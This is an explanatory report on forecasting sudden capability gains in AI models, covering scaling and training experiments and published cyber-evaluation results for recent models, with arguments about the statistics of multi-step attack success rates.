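Training loss usually falls predictably with scale, so some researchers use it to forecast scores on particular tasks. Zhao and colleagues argue that this cannot work for abilities that differ between runs. Good performance on the training distribution did not guarantee a new ability in their addition experiment, where one-layer networks were perfectly accurate on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but none could add longer ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

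Fine-tuning a small model, which means training it further on examples of a task, may also help predict what larger models can do. If the small model acquires an ability after a little of this training, a larger one may acquire it from general training alone. The Qwen experiment gives this some support, because adding task data changed the distribution of scores in much the same way as using the larger model. But the experiment compared only two model sizes, with different training times, which is not enough to predict where a third would succeed.

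Baherwani and colleagues' method has a different limitation. They copied attention patterns from a checkpoint that already had the ability, so the method explains a jump only after it has happened. Forecasting a jump would require detecting the patterns while they were still forming, or calculating from the data when the model should learn them.

### Jumps between released models

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%). This was the largest gain among the three test suites Irregular used.

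In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model showed continued improvement on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. It described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. If a long attack requires success at every stage, one would expect a larger gain on multi-step attacks.

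Models completed those attacks in some attempts and failed in others. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, success per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% for overall success to rise from 30% to 60%. With ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to chance. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. However, a model that fails all ten attempts may still be capable of the attack, since one that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

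In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the model Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in its ability to exploit software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, partly because spending on the search had also increased sharply. A larger investment in training could put a model seven months ahead without the model crossing any threshold. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos does not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models.

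Successive models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it improved alignment through changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Those changes concern safety, but they show that one aspect of a model's behaviour can depend on several stages of training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's finding that recent cyber gains extend beyond a single model family. The gains are therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of one company's model, but the finding doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effects of larger models and better training methods.

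Researchers cannot identify a sample-size threshold from a capability jump between two released models. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, for example, provides only one model on each side of the jump, and the public doesn't know how many relevant examples either model saw. To find a threshold, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different numbers of relevant examples, with several seeds for each number. They would then have to repeat the experiment on larger versions of the problem to see whether the rise in performance became sharper, and check whether an internal representation changed at the same point.
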